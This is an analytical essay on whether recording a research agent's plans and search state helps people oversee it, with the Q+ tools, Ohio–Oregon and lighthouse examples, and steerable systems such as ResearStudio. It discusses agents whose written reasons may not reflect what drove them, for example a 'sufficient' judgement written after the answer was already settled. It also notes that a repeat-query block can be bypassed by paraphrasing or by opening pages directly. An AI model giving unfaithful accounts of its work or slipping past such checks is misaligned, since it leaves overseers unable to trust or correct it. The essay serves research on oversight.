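# Does making a research agent's search state visible improve oversight?

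## What a research agent does and what an observer can see

A deep-research agent is an AI system that answers a question, or writes a report on it, by planning an inquiry, searching the web and combining what it reads over many steps. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity all offer one, and open-source versions exist. According to OpenAI's *deep research* guide for developers, one task can draw on hundreds of sources and take tens of minutes. The user receives a finished document with citations. Most readers wouldn't have time to retrace the choices behind it, such as which queries the agent ran, which pages it skipped and why it stopped when it did.

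Some designers therefore make the agent write down its choices as it goes. *EigentSearch-Q+* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a search agent tools for recording plans and judgements, and describes the resulting decisions as "explicit, auditable, and directly linked to subsequent actions". Writing down a decision should make errors in it easier to spot. That expectation depends on several separate assumptions, which are easier to distinguish in a concrete run.

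### One question through the loop

In conventional retrieval-augmented generation, a language model writes an answer from documents fetched from a prepared index. By contrast, the survey *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a deep-research agent as a system that plans its own queries, gathers and filters evidence, maintains a working memory and writes an answer that cites its sources.

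In a research agent, a language model chooses each step, and an ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries that step out. The model sends the harness tool calls, which are structured requests with named arguments, and the harness executes or records them. For example, a search call has a query as its argument. The harness sends the query to a search engine and returns the results to the model.

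*OpenSaC* (2026), a paper on search software for research agents, uses the example of comparing labor markets across states. Suppose a user asks whether conditions for workers improved more over the past year in Ohio or in Oregon. The agent first splits the question into smaller ones about unemployment, employment and earnings in each state. Some agents write all their sub-queries in one pass, which Shi and colleagues call parallel planning. Others plan sequentially, basing each new query on earlier results, or explore a tree of alternatives and prune it. The Ohio and Oregon question calls for sequential planning because the agent has to see some data before it can identify which definitions to reconcile.

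Next, the agent searches and reads. For Ohio, it opens a state agency's table with the seasonally adjusted unemployment rate, which leaves out regular yearly swings such as holiday hiring. For Oregon, it opens a newspaper article that gives the unadjusted rate. The agent should notice that the two rates are not comparable and search for Oregon's adjusted rate, but it might just record both percentages and continue.

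The agent then writes the report if it judges that it has enough evidence. Otherwise, it goes back to planning or searching. In the bad run, the report's comparison is wrong even though both citations link to working pages and each page contains the number next to its citation.

### The state between steps

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, give a compact notation for this loop:

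$$a_t = \pi(s_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = U(s_{t-1}, a_t, o_t), \qquad r = G(s_T)$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the research state before step $t$, which consists of the current plan, the evidence so far and any intermediate notes. The agent's policy $\pi$ uses that state to pick an action $a_t$ (plan, search, read, analyze or synthesize), which produces an output $o_t$. The update rule $U$ then combines the old state, the action and the output into the new state $s_t$. After the last step, $T$, the agent generates the report $r$ from the final state.

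Suppose the agent reads the Oregon article at step 7. Then $s_6$ holds the plan and the Ohio table, $a_7$ is "read", and $o_7$ is the text of the article, including the word "unadjusted". The contents of $s_7$ depend on the update $U$. If $U$ keeps the percentage but drops "unadjusted", the agent can recover the word only by opening the article again. A log may still contain the full article, but the logged text can't affect the report, because the report is a function only of $s_T$.

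The symbol $o_t$ also covers both external evidence, which the agent gets by searching or reading, and text that the model itself writes when it plans, analyzes or synthesizes. The update rule adds both to the state, so a later step may build on the model's own earlier guess in the same way as on a sentence from a statistics agency.

A web research agent's search state consists of the queries proposed and run, the sources read, the evidence kept, the candidate answers and the judgement whether to stop. *Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the components for an agent that finds documents and leaves the writing to another model. They include a pool of candidate documents, a smaller set that the agent has chosen to keep, a history of searches, a record of which claims the agent has checked against which documents, and the remaining budget. The program keeps track of all of these,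 and the model decides what to search for, what to keep, what to verify and when to stop.

The model may not receive all of this state. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to supply whatever the model needs each time. In a simple design, the program resends the entire transcript. *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents H-Search, a system that instead writes a new summary of the state for each decision and includes only a limited window of recent interactions. An observer who finds a fact in the full stored state could therefore wrongly assume that the model had received that fact when it made its choice.

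### Enforced state and declared state

How much an observer can rely on recorded search state depends partly on whether it is enforced or declared. Enforced state is kept by the program and limits what the agent can do next. Declared state is what the model writes about its own search, such as a plan or a statement that the evidence is sufficient.

H-Search contains an example of each kind of state, and the first is enforced state. Once a search has produced candidate documents, the program offers the model only two actions, reading a document and selecting documents to keep. Once the model has selected some evidence, the program removes those two actions and leaves only "Judge sufficiency". The program applies the restriction when it lists the available tools for the model and again before it executes the model's reply. An observer can be confident that the agent did not run another search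 between selecting evidence and judging it, because the program would not have executed one.

The model's answer at this gate is declared state. It replies either "finish" or "continue_search", and if it continues, it must name a missing fact or supply a query. The program can guarantee that the model made a judgement at this point in the run, but it can't check whether the judgement was correct. In the labor-market example, the gate would also open for an agent that had overlooked the mismatch between the two rates.

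Wang and colleagues instruct the model to choose "finish" when the selected documents cover the question, but also when it can only ask for "more" or "better" evidence without naming a target. A "finish" in the record may therefore mean that the model judged the evidence complete, or that it had a doubt too vague to turn into a query. The program can also end a run itself, for example when the agent reaches the turn limit. Wang and colleagues log the model's raw outputs separately from the actions the program executed, so an observer can at least tell whether the model chose to stop or the program ended the run.

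Many agents combine the two kinds of state. The Q+ tools of *EigentSearch-Q+* record plans and progress judgements in the model's words, while the program refuses to run the same query twice. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, supplies a tool that lets an agent write and update its own to-do list, which is entirely declared state. OpenAI's developers' guide describes a very simple form of enforcement, a cap on the total number of tool calls.

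Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, make a finer distinction between the ways a program can use the state. Their agents carry out assigned office projects, such as a procurement plan, rather than web research, but the same terms apply. A program can display the state to the model as a checklist, direct the model by spelling out what the state implies for the current turn, or enforce the state by refusing actions that violate it. In their enforcing design, a step counts as done only when the program holds a receipt showing that the step ran, whatever the model claims. They contrast this with a ledger that the agent fills in itself, where writing "DONE" is enough.

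Enforced state can also be wrong. A program that marks a page as read whenever the server returns something will do so even if the server returned a login screen. An engineer can find the rule that caused this error in the code, but a declared plan has no equivalent rule to look up. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in a different survey also titled *Deep Research*, want agents to produce plans that people can inspect, but they warn that a structured format does not make a plan consistent and that hallucinated steps in it can pass errors on to later stages.

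### The log, the declarations and the reasoning behind them

An observer of a run might want three things. The first is the log of actions and results, which shows that the agent opened the Oregon article at step 7 and what text came back. The second is the search state the agent declares, such as a note that it has found comparable unemployment rates for both states. The third is the reasoning that led the agent to open that article and write that note. The log is the easiest to obtain, and the reasoning is by far the hardest.

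A run's trajectory is the complete record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. A trace is the part of the trajectory that a given observer can see, possibly in summarized form. Different observers of the same run get different traces. In late 2026, a user of OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* can read the proposed plan, follow progress during the run, and afterwards open a list of the sources used and a history of the agent's activity. A developer who calls OpenAI's research models from a program receives a list of the model's actions, including each search, page opened and lookup within a page, followed by the final text with citations.

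An observer cannot read all the text that the model generates before it responds. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide explains that these models first produce internal reasoning tokens, which help with planning and tool use. Developers can request the tokens, but OpenAI's *websocket events* reference says they are returned in an encrypted form that people cannot read, though a program can pass it into the next turn. Developers can get readable summaries instead, and Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* also has a setting for summaries of the model's thinking.

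Implicit reasoning is processing that shapes the agent's choices but does not appear in the trace. It includes withheld reasoning tokens and computation inside the neural network that never becomes text. For example, the model may have learned a strong association between Ohio and industrial decline from its training data. That association could affect how it words queries and which search results it chooses without leaving an odd-looking entry in the log. Publishing the reasoning tokens would expose some of this processing but not all of it, since the association might never be put into words.

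### Transparency, faithfulness and oversight

An agent is transparent to an observer to the extent that the observer has access to information about its run. Faithfulness is how accurately that information describes the agent, so a faithful stated reason or plan reflects what actually drove the agent's behaviour. Oversight means that someone can notice an error and correct it.

A transparent trace is not necessarily a faithful account of why the agent acted as it did. Suppose the agent writes, before opening the Oregon article, that it chose the article for its recent figures. That may be true, or the agent might have opened whichever result came first and mentioned recent figures only because such remarks tend to precede such choices. The trace would be the same in both cases, so reading it more closely would not distinguish them. Someone would have to change the conditions, such as the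 order of the results, and see whether the choice changes, which is roughly how tests of faithfulness work. A trace can also omit the deciding consideration even if every statement in it is true.

Even a faithful and complete record does not guarantee oversight. The word "unadjusted" may appear in the trace, but in the middle of an article at step 7 of 60. Adding detail makes the agent more transparent but also makes the relevant detail harder to find. A reader who finds it still needs a way to act on it. If the history is available only after the report is finished, the reader can correct the text by hand or run the agent again, which may repeat the mistake.

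A reader can also catch errors without seeing the agent's reasoning. Anyone who opens the two cited pages can see that one rate is adjusted and the other is not. Citations are enough for checking grounding, which is whether the agent's sources support its claims, but they don't reveal omissions. Suppose the agent planned to look up earnings, never ran the query, and declared the evidence sufficient. The report would then contain no false statement about earnings and no citation to check. A labor economist might notice that the topic was missing, but most readers would not. A list of queries proposed but never run would reveal the omission, and this seems to be the strongest reason for making search state visible.

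### Four questions for any such system

The claim that visible search state improves oversight therefore breaks down into four questions. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Does the record contain the relevant state? This is a matter of design, and the system's documentation or code can usually settle it. For the Oregon error, the relevant state includes the text of the article and whatever the agent wrote down after reading it.
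2. Is the record faithful and complete? For logged actions, an engineer can check the program. For declared plans and reasons, only an experiment that intervenes on the agent says much.
3. Can a reader find errors with it? The reader may be a person or another AI model. A test needs runs with known errors, and ideally a comparison group that works without the record.
4. Does acting on those errors improve the outcome? That requires comparing final answers with and without the correction, and counting the cases where a reader "corrects" something that was right.

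A system can do well on a later question after failing an earlier one, as the reader with the two citations does. But success on an earlier question does not establish success on a later one. Showing that an agent writes out its plan answers only the first question, and only for plans. If the agent's accuracy rises after it starts writing plans, that answers none of the four questions, because writing the plan may have helped the model with no observer involved.

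## Q+: query planning and evidence selection as tool calls

Zhang and colleagues claim that Q+, their set of tools for recording a research agent's decisions, makes the agent more accurate and easier to inspect. They tested accuracy on about 2,600 questions. They support the claim about inspection by arguing from the tools' design and presenting four example runs.

Q+ is an add-on to Eigent, an open-source system that divides computer work among several AI agents. One of these, the browser agent, can search Google, open web pages and click through them, take notes and run commands in a terminal. Zhang and colleagues, who demonstrated Q+ at a conference on agentic systems in May 2026, replaced only the browser agent's search tool.

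### The think tool

Q+ takes its basic idea from the "think" tool, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described in March 2025. Most tools do something outside the model, such as running a search or changing a booking, but the developer Willison (2025), in *The "think" tool*, remarked that this one does nothing at all. It takes a single argument, a piece of text called "thought", and only adds it to a log. According to the definition the model reads, the tool won't fetch information or change any data.

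The tool can still affect the agent's behaviour, because a language model produces each word from the text before it. If a customer service agent writes the thought "this ticket is non-refundable, so I have to check the 24-hour rule", the model produces its next call from text that includes that sentence. The tool gives the model a chance to work through a result during a task, before acting on it.

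Anthropic measured the effect with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. On the airline tasks, which have complicated rules, the success rate rose from 0.370 to 0.570 when the model had the tool and the prompt included examples of how to reason about a request. Without the examples, the gain was much smaller. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised the rate from 0.783 to 0.812. Anthropic found no benefit on tasks that need only one tool call or have few rules to follow. Anthropic hopes developers will build more "transparent" systems this way, but its post reports only measurements of task success.

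A more elaborate version of the idea still requires little from the program around the tools. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.toolkits.thinking_toolkit*, from the open-source project that supplies Eigent's infrastructure, defines seven tools with names such as "plan", "hypothesize" and "critique". It is a general toolkit, not the code of Q+. When the model calls "plan", the program appends the model's text to a list and returns the same text. The other six tools do the same, but each first checks that some earlier list isn't empty. The agent can't record a hypothesis until it has recorded a plan, although an empty string would count as one. In the terms used above, the program partly enforces the order of these records, but their content is entirely declared.

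### Four tools and two sets of queries

Q+ replaces the single free-form thought with four specialized tools. Each tool has typed arguments, which are named fields that accept a fixed kind of content. Zhang and colleagues have the model use these fields to record the inputs and outputs of a reasoning step.

The agent calls `plan_next_searches` to identify missing information and propose queries that might find it. These queries reword the original question, broaden it or split it into parts. The agent then calls `select_query_and_search` to pick one query and run it. After opening a page with its ordinary browser tools, it can call `extract_relevant_details` to write down the parts relevant to the question, since a snapshot of a web page may be very long. Finally, it calls `analyze_search_progress` to record whether it judges the evidence sufficient to answer.

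Zhang and colleagues describe all four tools as "trace-only", meaning that they record reasoning and retrieve nothing. That isn't quite right for `select_query_and_search`, which replaces the Google search tool and sends a query to Google. A record of that call is therefore evidence that a search took place, while a recorded plan shows an observer only that the model wrote one.

The program behind the tools keeps two sets of queries, the frontier and the explored set. Planning adds the model's proposed queries to the frontier, and running a query moves it to the explored set.

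The word "frontier" comes from classical search algorithms, such as those that find a route through a maze. The textbook chapter *A Generic Searching Algorithm* describes how such an algorithm keeps a frontier of partial paths. It repeatedly removes one, checks whether it reaches the goal, and if not, adds every path that extends it by one step. The rule for choosing the next path defines the search strategy. In a finite maze without loops, an empty frontier proves that there is no route left to try, because the algorithm has added every possible extension. In Q+, the model generates the extensions itself, so an empty frontier means only that the model has no unused proposals. If the model never proposed the right query, that query won't be in either set.

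The agent also doesn't have to follow the frontier. Zhang and colleagues call the two sets a "soft constraint". The only hard rule they describe is that if the agent tries to rerun a query in the explored set, the program rejects it and returns an error.

Repetition is common enough to justify a rule. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of 14.44 million agent search requests, includes "repetition-aware stopping" among its lessons for designers. The Q+ rule is narrower because it stops only the repeated query and lets the run continue.

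How much the rule prevents depends on what counts as a repeat. If the program compares the exact text of queries, an agent can get around the block by changing one word. Comparing their meaning would catch more repetition but might also block a useful refinement. Zhang and colleagues don't specify the comparison in their paper or in the README of their code repository, CAMEL-AI's *Eigent Search (Q+)*. It is therefore unclear whether a paraphrase passes, and an observer can't rely on the block to rule out repeated searches.

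The browser agent can also bypass the search tool by opening any address directly or fetching pages from its terminal. Those actions would appear in the full trajectory, but nothing in the description of Q+ suggests that they would enter either set.

### A two-hop question

To answer a two-hop question, the agent has to find one fact in order to look for another. For the invented question "Where was the architect of the Marrow Bay lighthouse born?", it needs the architect's name before it can search for a birthplace.

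Suppose the lighthouse has a complicated history. Edwin Carle designed the first tower, which burned down in 1902, and Ruth Amsel designed the one that stands there today. The question is about the present lighthouse, so the right answer is Amsel's birthplace. In the run below, the agent uses three queries:

- A: "Marrow Bay lighthouse architect"
- B: "Marrow Bay lighthouse history"
- C: "Edwin Carle architect birthplace"

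| Call | What happens | Frontier afterwards | Explored afterwards | Kind of state added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `plan_next_searches` | The model notes that it needs the architect's name and proposes A and B | A, B | empty | Declared |
| 2. `select_query_and_search` | The program runs A | B | A | Enforced |
| 3. `extract_relevant_details` | The model writes "Architect: Edwin Carle" | B | A | Declared |
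| 4. `plan_next_searches` | The model notes that it needs Carle's birthplace and proposes C | B, C | A | Declared |
| 5. `select_query_and_search` | The model asks for A again, and the program returns an error | B, C | A | None; the program applies the block |
| 6. `select_query_and_search` | The program runs C | B | A, C | Enforced |
| 7. `extract_relevant_details` | The model writes "Carle was born in Wenbury" | B | A, C | Declared |
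| 8. `analyze_search_progress` | The model writes "Sufficient: architect and birthplace both found" | B | A, C | Declared |

The agent opens a web page before call 3 and another before call 7. It uses the ordinary browser tools for this, so neither set changes. After call 8 it gives the wrong answer, "Wenbury".

The explored set is the most reliable part of this record. If the program works as described, A and C are there because the program ran them. The frontier is harder to classify. The program stores it, but the model wrote its entries and can ignore them, so it is best read as declared state that the program maintains.

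An observer has two chances to catch the mistake. The first is the leftover query B, which would probably have turned up the fire. But a leftover query isn't itself a sign of error, since an agent that finds a good answer early also leaves queries unused. The second is call 3, where the page the agent had just opened described both towers but the model's extract mentions only one architect. Anyone who compares the extract with the stored page can see the omission. The Q+ record helps here because it shows where the agent reduced a long page to a few words.

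The last entry doesn't help. The model wrote "sufficient" because it had filled both of the gaps it had identified itself. A reader who looked only at the progress judgements would see each step follow from the one before.

### Accuracy with and without the tools

Zhang and colleagues tested four setups on each of four language models: no tools, Google search only, the plain browser agent, and the browser agent with Q+. The last two are the relevant comparison here because they differ only in the Q+ tools.

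The Q+ evaluation used four benchmarks. SimpleQA-Verified consists of short factual questions with a single undisputed answer. FRAMES has questions that require combining several sources, and WebWalkerQA tests whether an agent can follow links through a website to the right subpage. X-Bench DeepSearch is a small set of difficult search tasks. All four require answers that a grader can mark right or wrong, so the results don't cover writing long reports.

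The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Zhang and colleagues added Q+ to the browser agent.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | Minimax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified (1,000 questions) | +0.8 | +2.3 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| FRAMES (824) | −0.8 | +0.6 | +5.7 | +1.3 |
| WebWalkerQA (680) | −0.6 | +5.6 | +4.4 | −1.5 |
| X-Bench DeepSearch (100) | +4.0 | +12.0 | +8.0 | +7.0 |
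| Weighted average | +0.1 | +3.0 | +3.8 | +0.6 |

The average gives each benchmark a weight in proportion to its number of questions. For GPT-4.1 mini it works out as

$$\frac{0.8 \cdot 1000 - 0.8 \cdot 824 - 0.6 \cdot 680 + 4.0 \cdot 100}{2604} \approx 0.05,$$

which rounds up to 0.1. In other words, the agent with Q+ got about one more question right out of 2,604. The corresponding figures are roughly 16 questions for Minimax M2.5, 78 for GPT-4.1 and 100 for GPT-5.1.

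The gains for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 look real, but the average gains for the other two models are small enough that they could easily be chance. If the two agents' successes were statistically independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of at most 1.4 points on a set of this size. The true standard error is probably lower, because both agents will tend to get the easy questions right. The large gains on X-Bench also deserve caution, as Zhang and colleagues point out for GPT-4.1 mini, because each question there is worth a full percentage point.

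It is also hard to tell what produced the gains. Each Q+ call has the model write a plan, an extract or a judgement that the plain agent doesn't have to write. Typed fields for queries and evidence may have helped, but so might writing more before acting, as the model does with the think tool. To separate the two explanations, the browser agent would need a plain think tool and would have to write a similar amount with it, but none of the four setups tests this.

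### The argument for inspection

Zhang and colleagues reasonably object that most existing agents either leave planning to the model's free-form reasoning or build it into a fixed workflow. An observer then has to extract the plan from loose text, or can learn little from the workflow about what the model decided. Q+ uses tool calls with typed arguments, so each decision has a known place in the trajectory. An observer can list the proposed queries or the progress judgements, then check the next call to see what the agent did. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the decisions "auditable" and "directly linked" to what the agent does next.

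Agno, which makes a framework for building agents, promises in its documentation for a similar set of tools, "You see exactly what the agent is thinking". A text field can't guarantee that, because the reason a model writes down may not be the one that drove its action. Zhang and colleagues make a more modest claim, and parts of it hold up.

The record is most reliable for searches, because the query that the model passes to `select_query_and_search` is the one Google receives. An auditor can check an extract against the stored page, but this means reading the long page that the extract was supposed to replace. For plans, an auditor can check whether the agent ran the queries it proposed, but this doesn't show whether the stated gap in knowledge was the reason for running them.

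The link is weakest for the judgement that the evidence is sufficient. An agent that writes "sufficient" and then answers may have settled on the answer first and written the assessment to match. An experimenter could test this by changing a recorded "insufficient" to "sufficient" mid-run and checking whether the agent stops. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this or any other test of faithfulness.

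The two sets that the program maintains, the frontier and the explored set, contain queries but not candidate answers. An agent that finds the right answer at step 10 and drops it at step 20 may therefore leave no trace in either set. An extract or a progress note might mention the lost candidate, but only if the model wrote it down. SearchAuditBench, a test of AI auditors, lists such mismanagement of candidates as one cause of failed searches.

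### Four chosen cases

The evidence that the trajectories are easier to understand comes from four case studies, all with GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues picked questions that the plain browser agent got wrong and the agent with Q+ got right, then read both trajectories to find out why.

The clearest case is a question about the schedule of a social event at ACL 2023, a conference on language technology. Both agents found the same overview of the program. The plain agent took an incorrect time from it, 6:00 to 10:00 PM. The agent with Q+ called `analyze_search_progress`, wrote that the information wasn't specific enough, and then found the event's own page, which gave the correct time of 7:00 to 10:30 PM. The next action fits the recorded judgement well, and it's plausible that the judgement led to it.

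In another case, about a television contest, both agents opened a page that contained the answer among many other song titles, and the plain agent picked the wrong song. The first extract by the agent with Q+ was also incomplete, but it then ran further searches that isolated the right title. In a third case, a long question about a film and a reality show contestant, the plain agent tried four broad paraphrases of the entire question without success, while the agent with Q+ split the question into parts. A block on exact repeats would not have stopped the paraphrases, so the planning tool probably explains the difference in this case.

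The paper's explanation of the remaining case doesn't match the arithmetic. The question asks how many years earlier Punxsutawney Phil, the groundhog said to predict the weather in Pennsylvania, would have had to be alive to make a prediction in the same state as the US capital. The benchmark's answer is 87. According to the paper, the plain agent failed because it used 1800, the year Washington became the capital, and calculated 1887 − 1800 = 77, while the agent with Q+ succeeded because it found the correct reference year, 1790. But 1887 − 1800 is 87, the benchmark's answer, and 1887 − 1790 is 97. The year 1800 also seems to be the correct one to use, because Philadelphia was the capital from 1790 to 1800.

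The paper may contain a misprint, since both reported results follow if the starting year was 1877, although Phil's first prediction is usually dated to 1887. Or the agent with Q+ may have reached the right number by faulty reasoning. Either way, subtraction shows that the explanation for why Q+ succeeded is wrong as printed. The full trajectory would presumably settle the matter, which is a reason to keep one. The case also shows that a tidy account of a run can be wrong even when the final answer is right.

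Even without this problem, the four cases could not show that Q+ makes errors easier to find. The selection rule excluded every run in which the agent with Q+ failed, and those are the runs an overseer most needs to understand. There were many such runs with GPT-4.1 mini, where Q+ scored lower than the plain agent on two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also knew the right answer and which agent had missed it, while someone overseeing a real run would know neither.

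The cases also contain some evidence against the need for such tools. The plain agent, which has no Q+ tools and leaves no typed record of its plans, made all four errors. Zhang and colleagues could still tell from its ordinary tool calls what had gone wrong in each case: the agent failed to split a question, relied on an overview that was outdated or too general, or got lost on a crowded page. Q+ might have made this diagnosis faster, or possible for someone less expert, but they didn't measure either.

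### Accuracy is a different quantity

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results suggest explicit tools can improve "both the robustness and the interpretability" of research agents. The accuracy figures are relevant to robustness but provide almost no evidence about interpretability.

The results for GPT-4.1 mini show that accuracy gains don't measure transparency. With Q+, that agent has the same typed fields to fill in as the agent on GPT-5.1, and an observer has the same opportunity to read them. Yet Q+ raised accuracy much more for GPT-5.1 than for GPT-4.1 mini, whose average barely changed.

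A test of the claim about inspection would compare how often and how quickly readers find the error in failed runs with and without Q+ records. Studies of other systems have asked readers to find errors, including one that examined whether people catch the mistakes of Magentic-UI, a web agent, when they can see its steps. Zhang and colleagues did not ask readers to find errors, and they turned off the feature that lets Eigent's browser agent ask a person for help. This was reasonable for a test of autonomous performance, but it meant that no one could have used the visible state to correct a run.

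### Whether the tools duplicate internal reasoning

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether Q+ complements a model's internal reasoning or just repeats it. They lean towards the first view when discussing their results, because Minimax M2.5, which is designed to reason before acting, still gained from the tools. They are more cautious in their limitations section, where they call for controlled comparisons.

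The caution is warranted. Minimax M2.5 gained only 0.6 points on average, and its score fell on WebWalkerQA. GPT-5.1, run with its reasoning turned off, gained 3.8. We would expect this pattern if the tools partly substitute for internal reasoning. The evidence is weak, though, because the two models differ in many other ways, and GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't a reasoning model, gained almost nothing. A better experiment would run a single model with its reasoning on and off, each time with and without Q+. If the gain disappeared when reasoning was on, the likely explanation would be that Q+ duplicates the model's reasoning.

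Anthropic changed its advice on the think tool in a note added in December 2025. It now recommends extended thinking, which is reasoning that Claude does before responding, over a dedicated think tool in most cases. Anthropic says extended thinking has improved and now offers similar benefits with better performance.

How useful the records are for oversight depends on whether the model does its planning in the tool call. If it does, the text in the field is at least part of the process that leads to the next search. If it has already planned internally, it can fill in the field afterwards to report its decision. That report may be accurate, but the agent could have acted the same way without it. A designer who cares only about the accuracy of the agent's answers would then have good reason to remove the tools, which would also remove the list of queries proposed but never run.

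## Research systems that let users see and change the plan

In the Q+ experiments, nobody could change the agent's plan during a run. Several other research agents show their work as they go and accept changes to it. With these, a user who notices at step 7 that the Oregon rate is unadjusted can tell the agent before it writes the comparison.

### What users of commercial products could see

For *InterDeepResearch*, Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight frequent users of deep-research products before building their own system. Each gave a task to their preferred product, watched it run, and said aloud when they would have liked to step in. One user of OpenAI's product could see that it was searching or reading a page, but not what it was searching for or what the page contained. Others couldn't tell how far the research had progressed or how one step depended on another. One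 described watching the research drift from what they wanted with no way to correct it. All eight wanted to steer the agent during the run.

Two papers describe similar limits on user control. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) compared products from Google, xAI and OpenAI and found that only Google's and xAI's let users intervene before the research began. It found no support in any of the three for changing the content during a run. *Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that Google's Gemini might propose a research plan, but users could not interrupt the research once it had started. The *ResearStudio* comparison may already be out of date for OpenAI, since ChatGPT now shows a proposed plan before the run.

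### How a change reaches the agent

*Enterprise Deep Research* (Prabhakar, Ram and colleagues, 2025) describes a Salesforce system that keeps its plan in a file called `todo.md`, which the user can watch during the run. Each task in the file has a description, a priority, a status such as "pending" or "completed", and a tag showing whether it came from the user's question, a gap the agent found, or a message from the user. The user changes the plan by sending messages, such as "focus on peer-reviewed sources".

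A user's message waits in a queue until the current round of searches ends. A language model then reviews the findings, the pending tasks and the queued messages, and decides which tasks to add, cancel or mark complete. In the next round, the model writes search queries from the updated list. Tasks from user messages get the highest priority, 10, compared with 9 for tasks from the original question and 7 for gaps the agent found. The program also filters the queries, for example to exclude terms the user has ruled out. In the 201 runs that Prabhakar and colleagues released, the average run had about seven rounds, so a user would get roughly half a dozen chances to redirect the agent.

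The status labels in `todo.md` are declared state, since the reviewing model marks a task as completed when it judges that the running summary covers it. The model can also clear a user's message from the queue as soon as it has created a matching task, before running any search for that task, so the message's disappearance doesn't show that the agent has acted on it.

ResearStudio lets the user edit the plan directly, whereas in Enterprise Deep Research a model first has to interpret the user's words. One model, the planner, writes a checklist in a file called `TODO.md`. A second model, the executor, works on the first unfinished item, and the planner then reviews the result and updates the list. The user can read the activity log and every file in the workspace, pause the run, edit the checklist or any other file, and resume. Pausing stops all calls to the language models. When the user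 saves an edit, the program overwrites the file and notifies the executor, so the agent continues from the user's own words.

Pan and colleagues put more effort into the display. Their system, InterDeepResearch, shows a running log in which the agent explains each action, a graph of which results each action drew on, and the full text of every search result, page and note. A user can select a claim and have another AI agent trace it back through the graph to its source. The user redirects the research by pressing stop and sending a message, which can quote any of the displayed text. Some participants in the later user study wanted more control. One asked to delete earlier material from the agent's context, and another asked to edit it.

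The program keeps user messages in the agent's context but replaces older search results and pages with pointers once the agent has processed them. This should help a user's correction last through a long run. It also means a user may be reading the full text of a page that the agent currently has only a pointer to.

Ye and colleagues built Deep Cognition, which displays the model's written reasoning, its search queries and a draft report that grows during the run. Users can pause the agent, edit the report, choose which queries to prioritize and name pages for it to read. A separate "preference agent" tracks which queries users modify and which pages they select, then adjusts later searches to match. Users may therefore influence later searches unintentionally. For example, someone who selects two newspaper articles out of curiosity might get more newspapers and fewer government tables in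 the next round.

### Why an edit is stronger evidence than a display

If an agent's plan lists "find Oregon's adjusted rate" and the agent next searches for that rate, someone who only watches can't tell whether the plan led to the search.

An edit can help to settle this. Write the agent's next action as

$$a = \pi(p, x),$$

where $p$ is the written plan and $x$ is everything else that affects the choice, including earlier results and the model's learned habits. Editing the plan replaces $p$ with $p'$ and leaves $x$ alone. If $\pi(p', x)$ differs from $\pi(p, x)$, then the plan has some causal role. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a careful experimenter would restart the agent many times from the same point, with and without the edit, and compare how often each action follows.

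This doesn't show that the plan contains everything that matters, because $x$ may still have a large effect. A user might add "compare earnings" to the plan and see the agent search for earnings at once. But the agent could still favour newspapers over state agencies because of a habit that isn't written in any plan, and editing the listed tasks wouldn't reveal it.

How the user makes the change also matters. In Enterprise Deep Research and InterDeepResearch, the user sends a request, so a change in behaviour may show only that the agent obeys requests. The agent could have been ignoring its own plan until then. ResearStudio allows a cleaner test because the user and the planner write in the same file. The executor could still give the user's edit extra weight because it is notified of the edit, but an experimenter could change the file without notifying it. Yang and Weng's experiments did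 not involve any edits.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an agent whose plan controls what it does, although the agent ran simulated errands, not research. The program turns each main step of a plan into exactly one action. When asked to make two currency exchanges, the model put both into a single step of its plan, so the agent made only one. No participant who had to accept this plan got the right result, even in the group that could correct individual actions. Of those who could edit the plan, 10% to 13% succeeded.

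### A plan that the program enforces

A program can also give a plan a causal role without any edits. *DuMate-DeepResearch* (2026), a technical report by the DuMate Team at Baidu, describes an agent whose plan is a graph of sub-tasks. At step $t$, the program lets the agent start only the sub-tasks in the set

$$F_t = \{v \in V_t : \chi(v) = 0 \text{ and } \chi(u) = 1 \text{ for every } (u,v) \in E_t\}.$$

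Here $V_t$ is the set of sub-tasks, an edge $(u,v)$ in $E_t$ means that $v$ depends on $u$, and $\chi$ is 1 for a sub-task that the agent has executed and 0 otherwise. If "compare the two rates" depends on looking up each rate, the agent can't start the comparison until it has executed both look-ups, but it can still look up the wrong kind of rate. The planner revises the graph after every round and may drop a branch it judges unproductive.

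The DuMate Team call their system auditable because it records how it interpreted the request, how it planned, which tools it called and what evidence they returned. They compare this record to the methodology appendix of a rigorous study. But their main experiments measure the quality of finished reports. The system scored 58.03% on DeepResearch Bench, which has 100 research tasks, and 61.95% on its successor, the best overall result in both comparisons. Neither benchmark requires anyone to read the record, so an unreadable one would not have changed the scores.

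The benchmark results for the steerable systems have a similar limitation. Prabhakar and colleagues disabled steering for their benchmarks, and neither Yang and Weng nor Pan and colleagues included human intervention in theirs. These tests can show that adding controls need not make an agent worse. ResearStudio, for example, answered 70.9% of the validation questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, compared with 67.4% for OpenAI's deep-research agent. Yang and Weng also take this result to show that "collaboration enhances, rather than sacrifices, capability", although the test involved no collaboration. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, object that existing benchmarks assess only single-shot outputs, so they don't show whether agents can use feedback to improve their reports.

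### Satisfaction and report quality

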